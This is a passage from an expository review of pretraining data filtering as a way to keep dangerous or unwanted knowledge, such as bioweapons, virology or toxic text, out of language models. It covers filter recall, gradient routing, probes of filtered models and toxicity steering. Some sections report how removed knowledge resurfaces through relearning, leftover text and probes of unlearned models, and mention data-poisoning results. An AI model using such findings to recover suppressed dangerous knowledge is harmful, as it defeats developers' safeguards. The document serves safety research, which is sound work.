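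The developer can lower the threshold to catch more, but the classifier's scores for harmless and unwanted text overlap, so each step down also takes in more harmless text. To see how fast the cost grows, suppose that the scores of harmless tokens follow a bell curve, that the scores of forget-domain tokens follow another of the same width, and that the two peaks lie four standard deviations apart. (The distance is invented for illustration, but it describes a good classifier.)

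| Recall | Forget-domain tokens left | Harmless tokens removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 billion | 0.4 billion | 91% |
| 95% | 250 million | 4.6 billion | 51% |
| 99% | 50 million | 23 billion | 18% |
| 99.9% | 5 million | 90 billion | 5% |

Raising recall from 95% to 99.9% removes another 245 million unwanted tokens, but also another 85 billion harmless ones. Much of this loss occurs because the forget domain is rare. With 99 harmless tokens for every unwanted one, even a low false-positive rate removes many harmless tokens. The harmless tokens nearest the threshold come mostly from neighbouring subjects, so those subjects lose text first.

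A developer can only estimate a filter's recall, using labelled examples that may differ from the real corpus. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents when they chose the filter for their experiment on weapons knowledge, so they had a language model write some. They used its answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions as harmless examples and its answers to questions about weapons as harmful ones. They scored their classifiers by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A large model that followed written instructions about what to flag did best, at 0.96, while a much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

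The large model took too much compute to run on the whole corpus, so Chen and colleagues tried using it to recheck what the small classifier had flagged. A model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone worked. The large model had the best test score as a classifier but made the worst filter, which Chen and colleagues could find out only by training a model on the filtered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the synthetic ones, and that instructions capture the definition of harm less well than examples do.

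### French from an English corpus

Whether 250 million leftover tokens matter depends on how much a model can learn from so little text. In the best-known case, which was accidental, OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on 40 gigabytes of web text in 2019. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that non-English web pages had been deliberately removed. A language detector found only 10 megabytes of French in what remained, or one part in 4,000. The leftover text in the example above is a larger share, about one part in 2,000.

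GPT-2 could nevertheless translate some French. Its translations were scored with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5, better than several systems built to translate without using translated examples, but far below the best of these, which scored 33.5. From English into French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. This gap is consistent with a model that has learned a little French and a lot of English. To translate into English, it needs to recognise only some of the French words and can predict the rest of a plausible English sentence.

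The remaining French was inside English pages. One article quotes a Canadian politician's remark in French and translates it, another quotes someone who prefers the French word for "perfume", and a third text puts a French question beside its literal English translation. A model learns far more from such fragments than their length suggests, because the writer has put an explanation for English readers next to them. The same is true of other subjects. A newspaper story about an outbreak may be mostly about politics and still explain in one sentence how the disease spreads.

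Rathi and Radford cite the 10 megabytes of French left in GPT-2's training data as a reason to filter tokens, because a document-level filter can remove the French in an English article only by deleting the whole article. (Alec Radford is also an author of the GPT-2 paper.) But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because nobody trained a second GPT-2 without that French. English and French share thousands of words, along with names and numerals, so a model that had read no French would also score above zero on translation.

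In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) searched for text in other languages by running a language classifier over every line of five well-known "English" corpora and part of a sixth, C4. They estimated that the corpora contained between 300,000 and 406 million tokens of other languages. C4 contained many such tokens, although its creators had used a classifier to exclude them. Hand-edited sources such as Wikipedia contained fewer.

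The classifier used for the audit makes mistakes too, so Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 lines from each corpus that it had flagged as non-English. Only 3 of the 200 lines from C4 were entirely in English, compared with 55 from a corpus of stories, many of them bits of dialogue. Most of the correctly flagged lines were entirely in another language, but some mixed two languages or paired a text with its translation, as in GPT-2's training data.

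They then tested what models trained on these corpora had learned from the leftover foreign text. In one test, they fitted a probe of the kind described earlier to the models' fixed activations to label parts of speech in about 50 languages. For the larger version of RoBERTa, whose training data was 0.78% foreign text, probe accuracy in a language correlated at 0.67 with the amount of that language in the data (1 would mean an identical ranking). Accuracy correlated much more weakly, at 0.30, with similarity to English, another possible explanation. T5 was trained on C4, where no foreign language made up more than 0.05% of the data, the same share as the leftovers in the worked example. Its activations still supported better tagging of German and Portuguese than those of a model deliberately trained on many languages.

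The correlation is stronger evidence than the accuracy, since probes can label parts of speech well even on an untrained network. But for T5 across all languages it was only 0.13, which Blevins and Zettlemoyer attribute to T5 turning many non-Latin characters into a single "unknown" token. Retraining the models on purely English text would show whether the leftover text in other languages produced the representations, but they doubt that anyone can assemble such text at this scale. That explanation therefore remains likely, but unproven. They also stress that these leftovers aren't a bad thing in a language model, though this is less true when the filter is meant to remove a dangerous subject such as nerve agents.

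### Labels flipped on purpose

Audits examine only the mistakes a filter already makes. To measure how mistakes affect a model, Rathi and Radford added them to their medical filter in known amounts and trained a model at each level.

The starting labels were already imperfect. No one had labelled web text token by token, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, most of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, and neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated one, so that the filter would flag all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word. The researchers then trained a small classifier to reproduce these labels. It reads text in both directions, because whether "virus" is a medical word may depend on what comes after it.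 The classifier disagreed with the labels on 11% of tokens.

To simulate a worse classifier, they flipped each of its decisions at random with probability r. A decision is then right if it was right and stayed, or was wrong and flipped, so with an original accuracy of a = 0.89 the error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

Flipping 5% of a filter's decisions raises its error rate from 11% to about 15%, and flipping 10% raises it to about 19%. At each level, Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 521 million weights and measured the compute slowdown in medicine. The slowdown fell as a power law of the error rate. The first few percentage points of added error caused most of this drop, and further errors made little difference, so the same reduction in errors increases the slowdown more when a filter is already accurate.

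Random flips may not behave like a real classifier's mistakes, however. They let through a little text on every medical topic, whereas a real classifier errs systematically. It may catch every drug name but miss folk remedies, leaving the model well informed about folk remedies but not about drugs. A filter with the same error rate could then look more or less effective depending on which topics the exam covers.

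Precision also depends on whether the filter removes whole documents or individual tokens, because even a correct decision about a document applies to all of its text. Rathi and Radford's token classifier had a lower test-set F1 than their document classifier (0.89 versus 0.94), but it made the better filter. They trained models at many thresholds, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For any given loss of performance in medicine, token-level filtering reduced performance in biology less than document-level filtering did.

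Token-level filtering also needs less careful labelling than one would expect. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of the sentence or document it came from, the resulting classifier was only slightly worse. They also trained large classifiers on the output of small, poor ones. The large token classifier outperformed the small one it was trained on, while the large document classifier did consistently worse than its small counterpart. Where good labels for a forget domain are scarce, this tolerance for poor labels may matter more than the difference in F1.

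### Confining a subject to removable weights

A filter can remove only the unwanted text it detects. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes training on everything, steering what the network learns about the unwanted subject into a small part of it, and deleting that part afterwards. The gradient is the set of corrections that training computes for the weights after each batch of text, and routing means choosing which weights receive them. Unlabelled text may follow the same route, because once some weights specialise in a subject, further text on that subject mostly changes those weights. Cloud and colleagues called this absorption, and reported that removal still worked when only half of the unwanted examples had labels.

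Shilov and colleagues compared a refined version with plain filtering. They reserved a small share of the weights in each layer for the domain they wanted the model to forget. On text labelled as part of that domain, the whole network made predictions, but training updated only the reserved weights. On text that was certainly harmless, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. All other text trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

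In the first experiment, a model with 64 million weights was trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the domain to be forgotten. The experimenters knew the language of every story, so they could mix any share of the Spanish into the unlabelled text. Plain filtering quickly became less effective when even a little Spanish was left in. With 1% of the Spanish mislabelled, the routed model was still almost as bad at Spanish as a model that had never read any, but its English was only about as good as the filtered model's had been after 80% of its training.

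The damage can also be measured in tokens. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the routed model read 144 million Spanish tokens without any steering. Its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so in effect under 1% of the unlabelled text reached the remaining weights. For a filter, the figure is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With routing, the leak also shrank as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights.

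The 1% figure probably makes the method look better than it is. Deleting weights can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to Spanish words, which raises its loss regardless of how much Spanish it knows. In their other measurements, Shilov and colleagues corrected for this by letting the model readjust its estimate of how common each token is. They left this correction out of the leak measurements to keep the comparison across sizes simple.

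Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by feeding the trained model Spanish text with all steering off and recording which weights the corrections would change. Relative to their size, the reserved weights got much larger corrections than the other weights. But the other weights got corrections of similar size from Spanish and from English, which is hard to reconcile with such a small leak. The researchers think the direction of the corrections must matter as well as their size, but they leave the question open.

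In the second experiment, the filtering mistakes arose naturally. A model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to forget. Wikipedia's own classifier assigned each article a single topic. Medical articles contain plenty of biology, so a filter that removes only biology articles misses much of it. Shilov and colleagues compared this weak filter with a strict one that also removes medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives the share of training compute that an unfiltered model could have skipped while still matching each model's loss, so a high figure means a large drop in ability.

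| Subject of the test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The two filters show on real data how much other knowledge can be lost for a small gain in recall. Deleting three more subjects raised the loss in biology from 95% to 96%, but raised the loss in those subjects from 7% to 67%. (The negative figures arise because the filtered models spent the freed training time on general articles.) Routing removed more biology than the strict filter and did less harm to the neighbouring subjects, but it was the only method that reduced general knowledge. Expressed as slowdowns, the biology losses are factors of about 20 for the weaker filter, 25 for the strict filter and 100 for routing. The first two are close to the factor of 30 that Rathi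 and Radford found for document-level filtering. The 100 is very approximate, since a loss rounded to 99% could correspond to any factor from 67 to 200.

A relearning test suggests that routing did more than hide the model's knowledge of biology. The routed model needed 92 million tokens of biology to get back to the unfiltered model's loss. The strictly filtered model needed the same number, the weakly filtered one needed 85 million, and a model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed 13 million. When Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models that were equally good at general knowledge, the routed model recovered faster than the weakly filtered one at first and then at the same pace, which suggests that some of its biology knowledge had been removed only superficially.

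*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to larger models and several subjects at once. Its networks have a shared core and a small added module for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can remove any module after training, or leave it in for users with a legitimate need, so one training run produces several models.

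Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by hiding half of them, using models with 400 million weights. Filtering then treated unlabelled virology as ordinary text. They report each result as the fraction of an unfiltered model's training needed to reach the same loss. On the four removed subjects, the filtered model scored 0.85 and the modular one 0.60, where lower means better removal. On everything else, they scored 0.99 and 0.96.

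The tests differ too much to compare the score of 0.60 directly with the much stronger Wikipedia result, where the corresponding figure would be 0.01. Each subject made up only about a quarter of a percent of the training data, and the core still contained general scientific papers. Predicting a virology paper depends in large part on knowing how scientists write, which no one tried to remove. With complete labels, the modular models behaved much like filtered ones, so the advantage of routing is that it copes better with missing labels.

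Roland and colleagues trained filtered models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. The gap between these and unfiltered models on the removed subjects kept widening with size, well beyond the 1.8 billion weights where Rathi and Radford stopped. However, they ran the two largest sizes only once, and with complete labels. Shilov and colleagues expect filtering mistakes to become more dangerous as models grow, because in data poisoning experiments the number of malicious documents needed to change a model's behaviour stayed about the same at larger sizes. Both findings can be true, because a poisoned model has to learn only one behaviour, for which a few hundred examples may be enough at any size, while a subject such as virology consists of thousands of separate facts. Dangerous knowledge could resemble either case, depending on whether the danger lies in general competence or in a single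 recipe.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely check what filters missed or wrongly removed for the models people use. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models released up to 2024. The earliest models, such as BERT, had no filter for harm. Developers then began publishing their filters, and C4 is available in both filtered and unfiltered form. Later reports were vaguer. Google's report on Gemini mentions filtering "based on our policies" but doesn't give the policies. Stranisci and Hardmeier found no mention of a filter for harm in the reports for ten model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. A few developers of open datasets, such as the makers of Dolma, are exceptions.

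Since then, leading developers have started filtering for dangerous knowledge, but the published accounts still omit information needed to judge the filtering. Chen and colleagues give their threshold, 0.939, but not the amount of data it removed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites successes of filtering, but also a case where it was ineffective, in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. Without figures for the data removed, nobody can tell whether the method failed or the filter had low recall.

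Full disclosure of the training data would show what a model was trained on, but not what it represents. In the experiment with children's stories, the routed model was trained on all the Spanish in the corpus and the filtered model only on what its filter had missed, yet the routed model ended up with less knowledge of Spanish. An audit of the two training sets would have predicted the opposite. A model can also sometimes infer a concept from related text that never mentions it, so finding no mention of the concept in the data doesn't show that the model lacks it. Auditors also have to search with a classifier, because nobody can read 500 billion tokens, and a classifier similar to the filter will miss the same passages.

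## Probes of filtered language models

Unlike exams and data audits, linear probes test a model's internal representations. The probes that Rathi and Radford fitted to their medicine-filtered models are the most direct evidence so far of what filtering leaves inside a language model. Recognition of medicine survived filtering much better than distinctions within medicine, but the loss of those distinctions appeared only with token-level filtering.

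### Medical or non-medical

The first probe classifies single tokens as medical or non-medical. Rathi and Radford fitted it to 2.05 million labelled tokens and searched each model for the layer where it worked best. The tokens came from the texts they used to build their filter. About three quarters of these texts were academic papers, and the rest were web pages. The papers covered biology and chemistry as well as medicine, so a probe that only detected scientific prose would have scored badly.

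The paper gives the scores only in a chart, and describes the filtered models as "only marginally worse" than the unfiltered ones. Small models with token-level filtering did worse, but the gap closed as the models grew. The chart also shows the filter itself for comparison, but the filter had the advantage of learning from four times as many labelled tokens and reading text in both directions. A language model's activations for a token depend only on the text up to that token.

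An experiment that Rathi and Radford ran while developing their filter suggests why filtering does so little damage here. They fitted the same kind of probe to several small language models, including one trained on educational web pages and another trained on a mix that was half biomedical papers. The extra medical text raised the probe's F1 from 0.830 to 0.834 on text like the probe's own training data, and lowered it from 0.880 to 0.877 on web pages. Making the models almost four times larger then raised the two scores to 0.856 and 0.894. Recognising medical words thus seems to depend more on a model's general language ability than on how much medical text it was trained on. However, all of these models were trained on some medical text, so the comparison can't show what happens without any.

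### Neurology or infectious disease

Rathi and Radford fitted the second probe, which separates neurology papers from infectious disease papers, only to their smallest models (61 million weights). They describe the probe as classifying tokens in the main text but documents in the chart's caption. Classifying documents would probably be easier, because pooling evidence from a whole paper makes almost any distinction easier.

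All the models separated neurology and infectious disease from non-medical text about equally well. The token-filtered models were substantially worse than the unfiltered model and the document-filtered model at distinguishing the two subjects from each other. The main text attributes this failure to filtering in general, but the caption attributes it only to token-level filtering.

That limit makes sense because a document-level filter leaves so much medical text behind. The token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the documents in the training data, but the document-level filter removed only 18% of documents. So at least 59% of all documents contained medical tokens and survived, which is 72% of the documents the filtered model was trained on. By the same arithmetic, at least 23% of the documents it was trained on were more than one-tenth medical. A model trained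 on obituaries that mention "stroke" and travel guides that mention "malaria" can learn something about which medical words go together.

Nobody has published results from this probe on a larger model. The gap might close with size, as it did on the first probe, but it might also widen, because filtering's effect on loss on medical text grew with size. A developer therefore can't use results from models with 61 million weights to determine whether a large filtered model can distinguish two dangerous subjects.

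### Words the model never read

Rathi and Radford suggest that a filtered model separates trained from untrained tokens, which would explain both results. This separation is enough for the first probe but doesn't help with the second, because the vocabularies of neurology and infectious disease are equally untrained.

A language model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector that is the same wherever the token occurs. Embeddings start out random, and training adjusts them to reflect how people use the words. Suppose that "stent", "epilepsy" and "cholera" are each a single token and that the filter catches every occurrence. With token removal, they never appear in the model's training input, so their embeddings stay about as random as they were at the start. These vectors don't encode that epilepsy is a brain disorder or that cholera is an infection. But all three may differ from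 the embeddings of ordinary words like "carpet" in some shared way, such as the vector's length, and a probe could detect that.

Some models, including the original GPT-2, use the same vectors for reading words and for predicting them. Training these models also lowers the probability of every word that didn't come next. This pushes the vectors of words that never come next in a similar direction, which would give them another similarity.

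In practice, filtering probably leaves few medical words wholly untrained. "Stroke" is also used in swimming and painting, so its embedding gets trained even if the filter removes all medical text. Many rarer words are made of tokens that also occur in other words, and some medical passages get past the filter.

Still, the idea is plausible, because ordinary language models seem to represent something similar. Researchers have found directions in these models' activations that separate familiar names, such as Michael Jordan, from unfamiliar ones, such as Michael Joordan. These directions also influence whether the model refuses to answer.

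### Other explanations

A simpler explanation fits both probe results equally well. A model that is competent in English can recognise a medical passage from the ordinary words around the medical terms. Even if it has never seen "tachycardia", it can easily infer from "She was taken to hospital with tachycardia" that the word is medical. The filter kept articles on health policy, pregnancy and wellness, so the filtered models were still trained on plenty of text about hospitals and patients. A model can recognise that a word is medical without knowing which branch of medicine it belongs to, which would explain the failure on the second probe.

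The first probe gives some reason to prefer this explanation. If untrained tokens were the main cue, the token-filtered models should have had an advantage, since they have the sharpest boundary between trained and untrained words. But the small token-filtered models did worse than the rest. The document-filtered models came close to the unfiltered ones even though most of the documents they processed contained medical words.

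Much of the probe's accuracy may also come from its own training rather than from the model's representations. Common medical words recur throughout the 2.05 million labelled tokens, so the probe can learn each one separately even if the words' embeddings are random. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* with the random-label control described earlier, but Rathi and Radford report no such correction.

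Memorisation could explain why the gap closed with size. The larger filtered models may look better at recognising medicine partly because their probes have more weights. A linear classifier with d inputs can usually fit arbitrary labels for up to about 2d random vectors. Activation vectors have 448 entries in the smallest model and 2,048 in the largest, so if medical embeddings were random, a probe could memorise about 900 medical words in the smallest model and about 4,100 in the largest.

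Rathi and Radford compared every filtered model with an unfiltered model of the same size, which is the most important control. But a probe on either model can memorise words, so a small difference between the two scores doesn't rule out memorisation. They report no probe of an untrained network and no classifier that uses only the words of the text. Either could show that recognition depends very little on what the model has learned.

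Among other checks, Kutluozen and colleagues propose running the probe backwards, which means predicting the activations from the property and measuring how much of their variation it explains. In their simulation with 1,024 units, the hidden quantities explained 99% of the variation in the trained network but only about 20% in the random one, although an ordinary probe worked equally well on both. This check would be hard to interpret in a filtered model, however, because untrained words might produce activations unusual enough to account for much of the variation.

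Another of their checks, which suits the problem better, was to fit the probe in one setting and test it in another. They used pictures drawn in two different styles. For medicine, one could fit the probe on research papers about the heart and test it on web pages about skin diseases, excluding any medical word that occurs in both, so that a probe that had memorised words would fail.

Even a probe that passed could still be detecting words the model wasn't trained on, whatever their subject. One way to check is to remove two unrelated subjects, such as medicine and chess, from the same model's training data and fit a probe to separate medical tokens from ordinary ones. If the probe then classified chess terms such as "zugzwang" and "fianchetto" as medical, it would be detecting untrained words, whereas if it classified them as ordinary, it would be detecting something about medicine. A simpler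 test that needs no new model is to put an invented word into a sentence about gardening and see whether the probe classifies it as medical.

### Reading a word without predicting it

Loss masking should leave more of a concept in the model's representations than token removal does, because the model still receives the masked words as input. From a sentence such as "After the cholera, the town dug a deeper well", it could learn that cholera is related to towns and water without learning to write about the disease.

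The second probe shows little benefit. Rathi and Radford report that the token-filtered models, as a group, are substantially worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. At 61 million parameters, having the words in the input was apparently not enough to preserve the distinction.

The largest models' answers suggest a difference, but not a consistent one. Asked whether diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, can be corrected, the model trained with loss masking recommended exercise and less sugar. Wellness articles give people with diabetes similar advice, and the filter was meant to leave those articles in the training data. The model trained with token removal wrote about the goals of therapy and the need for empathy, as if the question were about counselling.

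On the treatment of an arterial thrombus, a blood clot in an artery, however, the model trained with token removal did better than the one trained with loss masking. It at least mentioned the heart and poor blood flow, while the loss-masking model described an infection of the heart and liver. Both models were also trained on 460,000 chat examples after pretraining, and the embeddings of any medical words in those examples would have received some training then.

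### Training a filtered model to refuse

If a filtered model can still recognise a subject, developers may be able to train it to refuse questions about that subject instead of answering them confidently and wrongly. Rathi and Radford tested this by training each of their largest models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and answer general requests normally. They then tried new questions of both kinds and had Claude Sonnet 4 identify the refusals. In a second version, the models learned to produce a single special token instead of a sentence.

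| Filtering | Medical questions | General requests | Version with a single token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token removal | Twice as many refusals as the unfiltered model | No notable increase | Substantially more medical refusals than the unfiltered model |
| Loss masking | Slightly fewer than the unfiltered model | No notable increase | About as many medical refusals as the unfiltered model |
| Document-level | Only slightly more than on general requests | Almost as many as on medical questions | Slightly fewer medical refusals, few general ones |

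Rathi and Radford conclude that token-level filtering makes a model easier to control. Their results support this for token removal but not for loss masking, which brought no improvement over the unfiltered model.

The contrast between the two token-level methods, token removal and loss masking, is the best evidence for the explanation about untrained words. After token removal, a medical question contains words that the model has hardly ever read, and these stand out. They stand out less after loss masking, because that model has read them many times. "Untrained" here has to mean hardly ever read, since neither model learned to predict the words.

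The document-filtered model may have trouble recognising medicine because it has lost much of the medical knowledge that the unfiltered model can use, but was trained on too many medical words for them to be unfamiliar. This can't fully explain its misplaced refusals, because the same model rarely refused general requests when it had to produce only a single token. Some of those refusals must come from learning to write them as sentences.

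If token removal doubled the refusal rate, the unfiltered model can have refused at most half of the medical questions, even though it knew the most medicine and had just been trained to refuse them. More refusal training might have raised its rate and removed the difference. The result held across three random seeds for refusal training, but this doesn't show how much it would vary across new pretraining runs.

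The models may also have learned to recognise the style of the questions. Rathi and Radford chose general requests whose sentences resemble the health questions, but the health questions people type into search engines have a recognisable style. A stricter test would include non-medical questions of the same form, such as "How can you tell the difference between a crow and a raven?" to match the question about a cold and Covid.

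If the models do rely on untrained words, developers can use this only to make a model refuse all filtered subjects together. Suppose a developer removes both virology and nuclear physics from the training data and later wants the model to refuse questions about virology but look up answers about nuclear physics. Both subjects would be equally unfamiliar to the model, and the poor results on neurology and infectious disease suggest that it would struggle to tell them apart. Toxic text is a different problem because, as Rathi and Radford note, the same words still appear in harmless contexts in the filtered training data.

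### Eighteen models to probe

All of these probe results come from one paper on one subject, and the largest model has 1.8 billion weights. Larger models suited to a second study are public, released by O'Brien and colleagues through EleutherAI. The model card for *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* lists 18 models with 6.9 billion weights. Most have checkpoints saved during training, with 101 for each model from the pretraining stage and 11 for each from the annealing stage. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite* also includes the random starting weights shared by all the pretraining runs, which can serve as the untrained-network control.

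The collection includes filters of three strengths. The score on the cloze version of the biothreat test falls from 36.3% without a filter to 29.4%, 25.7% and 24.4% as the filter gets stronger, where guessing would get 25%. Probes of these four models could show whether the internal representation weakens along with the score or remains after the score reaches chance.

Another model that scored 24.4% was trained on the unfiltered data. Its developers then suppressed the knowledge by combining a form of adversarial training with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that pushes the model's activations on text from the domain to be forgotten away from their original directions. The test can't distinguish this model from the strongly filtered one, but a probe might, since *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that probes recover supposedly unlearned content from the activations of other models.

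Researchers could also use the checkpoints to follow a concept through training. Between the end of pretraining and the end of annealing, the unfiltered model's score rose from 38.3% to 43.0% on the robust multiple-choice questions, but only from 36.1% to 36.3% on the cloze test. The model may have learned more about answering multiple-choice questions than about biology, and probes at each checkpoint could help distinguish the two.

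Wang and colleagues followed 12 linguistic concepts through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models, which share an architecture with the Deep Ignorance models. At each checkpoint, they fitted a probe and measured how sensitive the model's next-token loss was to changes along the probe's directions, compared with changes along the directions of a probe trained on random labels. For 9 of the 12 concepts in the larger model, this sensitivity first peaked before the probe's score rose most steeply. Their method could show whether a medical distinction that a probe can read in a filtered model affects the model's predictions.

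There seems to be no published study that probes the Deep Ignorance models for what the filter removed. The closest use of them is in *Bergson* (2026), which presents software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data. *Bergson* trained the strongly filtered model on 130 million tokens, mostly from biothreat-related papers, and estimated how much each token contributed to its performance on the biothreat questions. Repeating the training without the most influential 10% of tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was left out. This shows that the model learned mostly from a small part of the text, but not what it represented before this training.

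*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) describes a linear probe, fitted to only 37 examples, that predicts how deadly a virus is from the activations of Evo 2, the DNA model trained without certain viral genomes. The probe performed 77% better on Evo 2 than on the language model Llama 3.1, and the researchers concluded that Evo 2 had probably acquired harmful knowledge despite the filtering. But almost any model trained on DNA should represent genomes better than a language model does. The probe could also do well by grouping closely related viruses, which have similar sequences and often similar effects. To show that the filter failed, the researchers would need to compare Evo 2 with a matched model trained on the excluded viruses and with an untrained network of the same architecture.

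## Experiments on toxic and harmful text

Toxic text, unlike medical text, has almost no vocabulary of its own. "Pig" appears in farming manuals, "stupid" in film reviews, and even slurs appear in history books and court reports. A toxicity filter therefore removes abusive uses of words, but a model can still learn almost every word it would need to be abusive from the text that remains.

Developers filter out such text despite the drawbacks for text about minorities described earlier. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, lists sexual content among the material that Beam's developers removed before pretraining. They combined this filtering with post-training, the later stages of training that teach a model to follow instructions and behave well. Several studies suggest that filtering makes post-training less effective, because a model pretrained on some abusive text is easier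 to keep polite afterwards. This seems to contradict the results on medicine and bioweapons.

### Less abuse, weaker detection

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on several versions of C4. For most versions, they removed documents that the toxicity classifier Perspective scored above some threshold. For one version, they removed the least toxic documents instead.

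They measured toxic output by giving the models prompts likely to draw out abuse and scoring the continuations with Perspective. They measured detection by training each model further on labelled examples of hateful and harmless text, then testing it on new examples. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| Documents removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Toxicity detection | Question answering |
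|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Most toxic, light filter | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Most toxic, medium filter | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Most toxic, heavy filter | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |

The heavy filter halved toxic output and lowered the detection score by a twentieth. Most of that drop came from two test sets that people had written to fool classifiers. On the harder of these, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6, while on a more ordinary set it fell only from 91.2 to 89.4. So the filtered model still recognised plain abuse but had more trouble with disguised abuse.

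The measured fall in toxic output is probably somewhat overstated, because the study used Perspective both to select documents for removal and to score the results, and toxicity classifiers often disagree with one another. The heavy filter also left the model with much less text, which could explain some of its decline in detecting toxicity. Having less text can't explain all of the decline, since the model trained without the least toxic documents also had less text and got better at detection.

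### Twelve patterns in four dimensions

Longpre and colleagues tested models that had not been post-trained to be polite. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that such tests miss the main benefit of toxic data. They propose that a model trained on more toxic text represents toxicity more distinctly, so developers can later suppress it with little effect on anything else.

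They started with a toy model. A network has to represent more features (properties of its input) than its activation vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where vᵢ is a vector of length 1 pointing in the feature's direction, which they find with a linear probe. The value is 0 if the feature is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it shares a line with one of them. They take the absolute value because two features that point in exactly opposite directions are as hard to separate as two that coincide.

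When two concepts are entangled, editing a model's activations to change one also changes the other. Suppose the direction for toxicity has a dot product of 0.8 with the direction for informal speech. Pushing the activations one unit away from toxicity then also pushes them 0.8 units away from informal speech, so the model becomes more formal as well as less toxic. With a dot product of 0.1, the same edit pushes them only 0.1 units away from informal speech.

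The toy data consisted of sequences from three repeating patterns over the same four symbols. Counting each starting point separately gives 12 features, and the network had only four dimensions for them. In that space, at least one pair of features must have an entanglement of

√((12 − 4) / (11 · 4)) ≈ 0.43.

Li and colleagues made one of the three patterns rare, varied its frequency, and trained ten networks on each mixture. Features of the common patterns had an average entanglement of about 0.8. Features of the rare pattern were more entangled, but their entanglement fell sharply towards the same level as the training data included more of the pattern. If toxicity behaves like the rare pattern, a filter that makes abusive text scarce also makes the concept of toxicity harder to isolate.

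### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li and colleagues tested this on a real language model by training versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. They used C4 as the clean text and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, as the toxic text. They kept the amount of C4 constant and raised the share of 4chan from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, so the total grew from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens. They trained each version twice.

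Li and colleagues then fitted linear probes for toxicity to the model with no 4chan data and the one with 25%. They used 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written remarks about minority groups that people have labelled as toxic or not. They fitted a separate probe to each of the 16 attention heads in each of Olmo's 24 layers. Attention heads are components that gather information from earlier tokens.

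Probes on the 4chan model were more accurate on average than probes on the model trained on C4 alone, by 0.67 to 1.18 points (95% confidence interval, p = 0.0002). This difference is small given how much the training data changed, so the C4 model had evidently learned most of what a probe needs to recognise a toxic remark. Li and colleagues focus more on the best heads than on the average, because the 4chan model had more heads with very high accuracy and their method for suppressing toxicity edits only the best ones.

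They also looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic tokens for the C4 model and 11 for the 4chan model. They did not measure entanglement in Olmo, so the claim that 4chan data made toxicity less entangled there rests on the toy model, the probes and the editing results.

Adding 4chan data also did little damage to other abilities. With the number of training tokens held equal, MMLU accuracy rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% when it made up 20% of the training data, then fell to 31.4% when it made up 25%. These differences are small, and all the scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

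### Steering away from toxicity

Li and colleagues suppressed toxicity by shifting the activations of 30 heads, as the model wrote, along a direction that the probes had linked to toxicity. They tried three strengths of this steering and, for comparison, a prompt asking for respectful language. They used Perspective to score the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 100, using 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to elicit abuse. The last two columns give the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model's general ability.

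| Treatment | ToxiGen, C4 only | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicity, C4 only | RealToxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Polite prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
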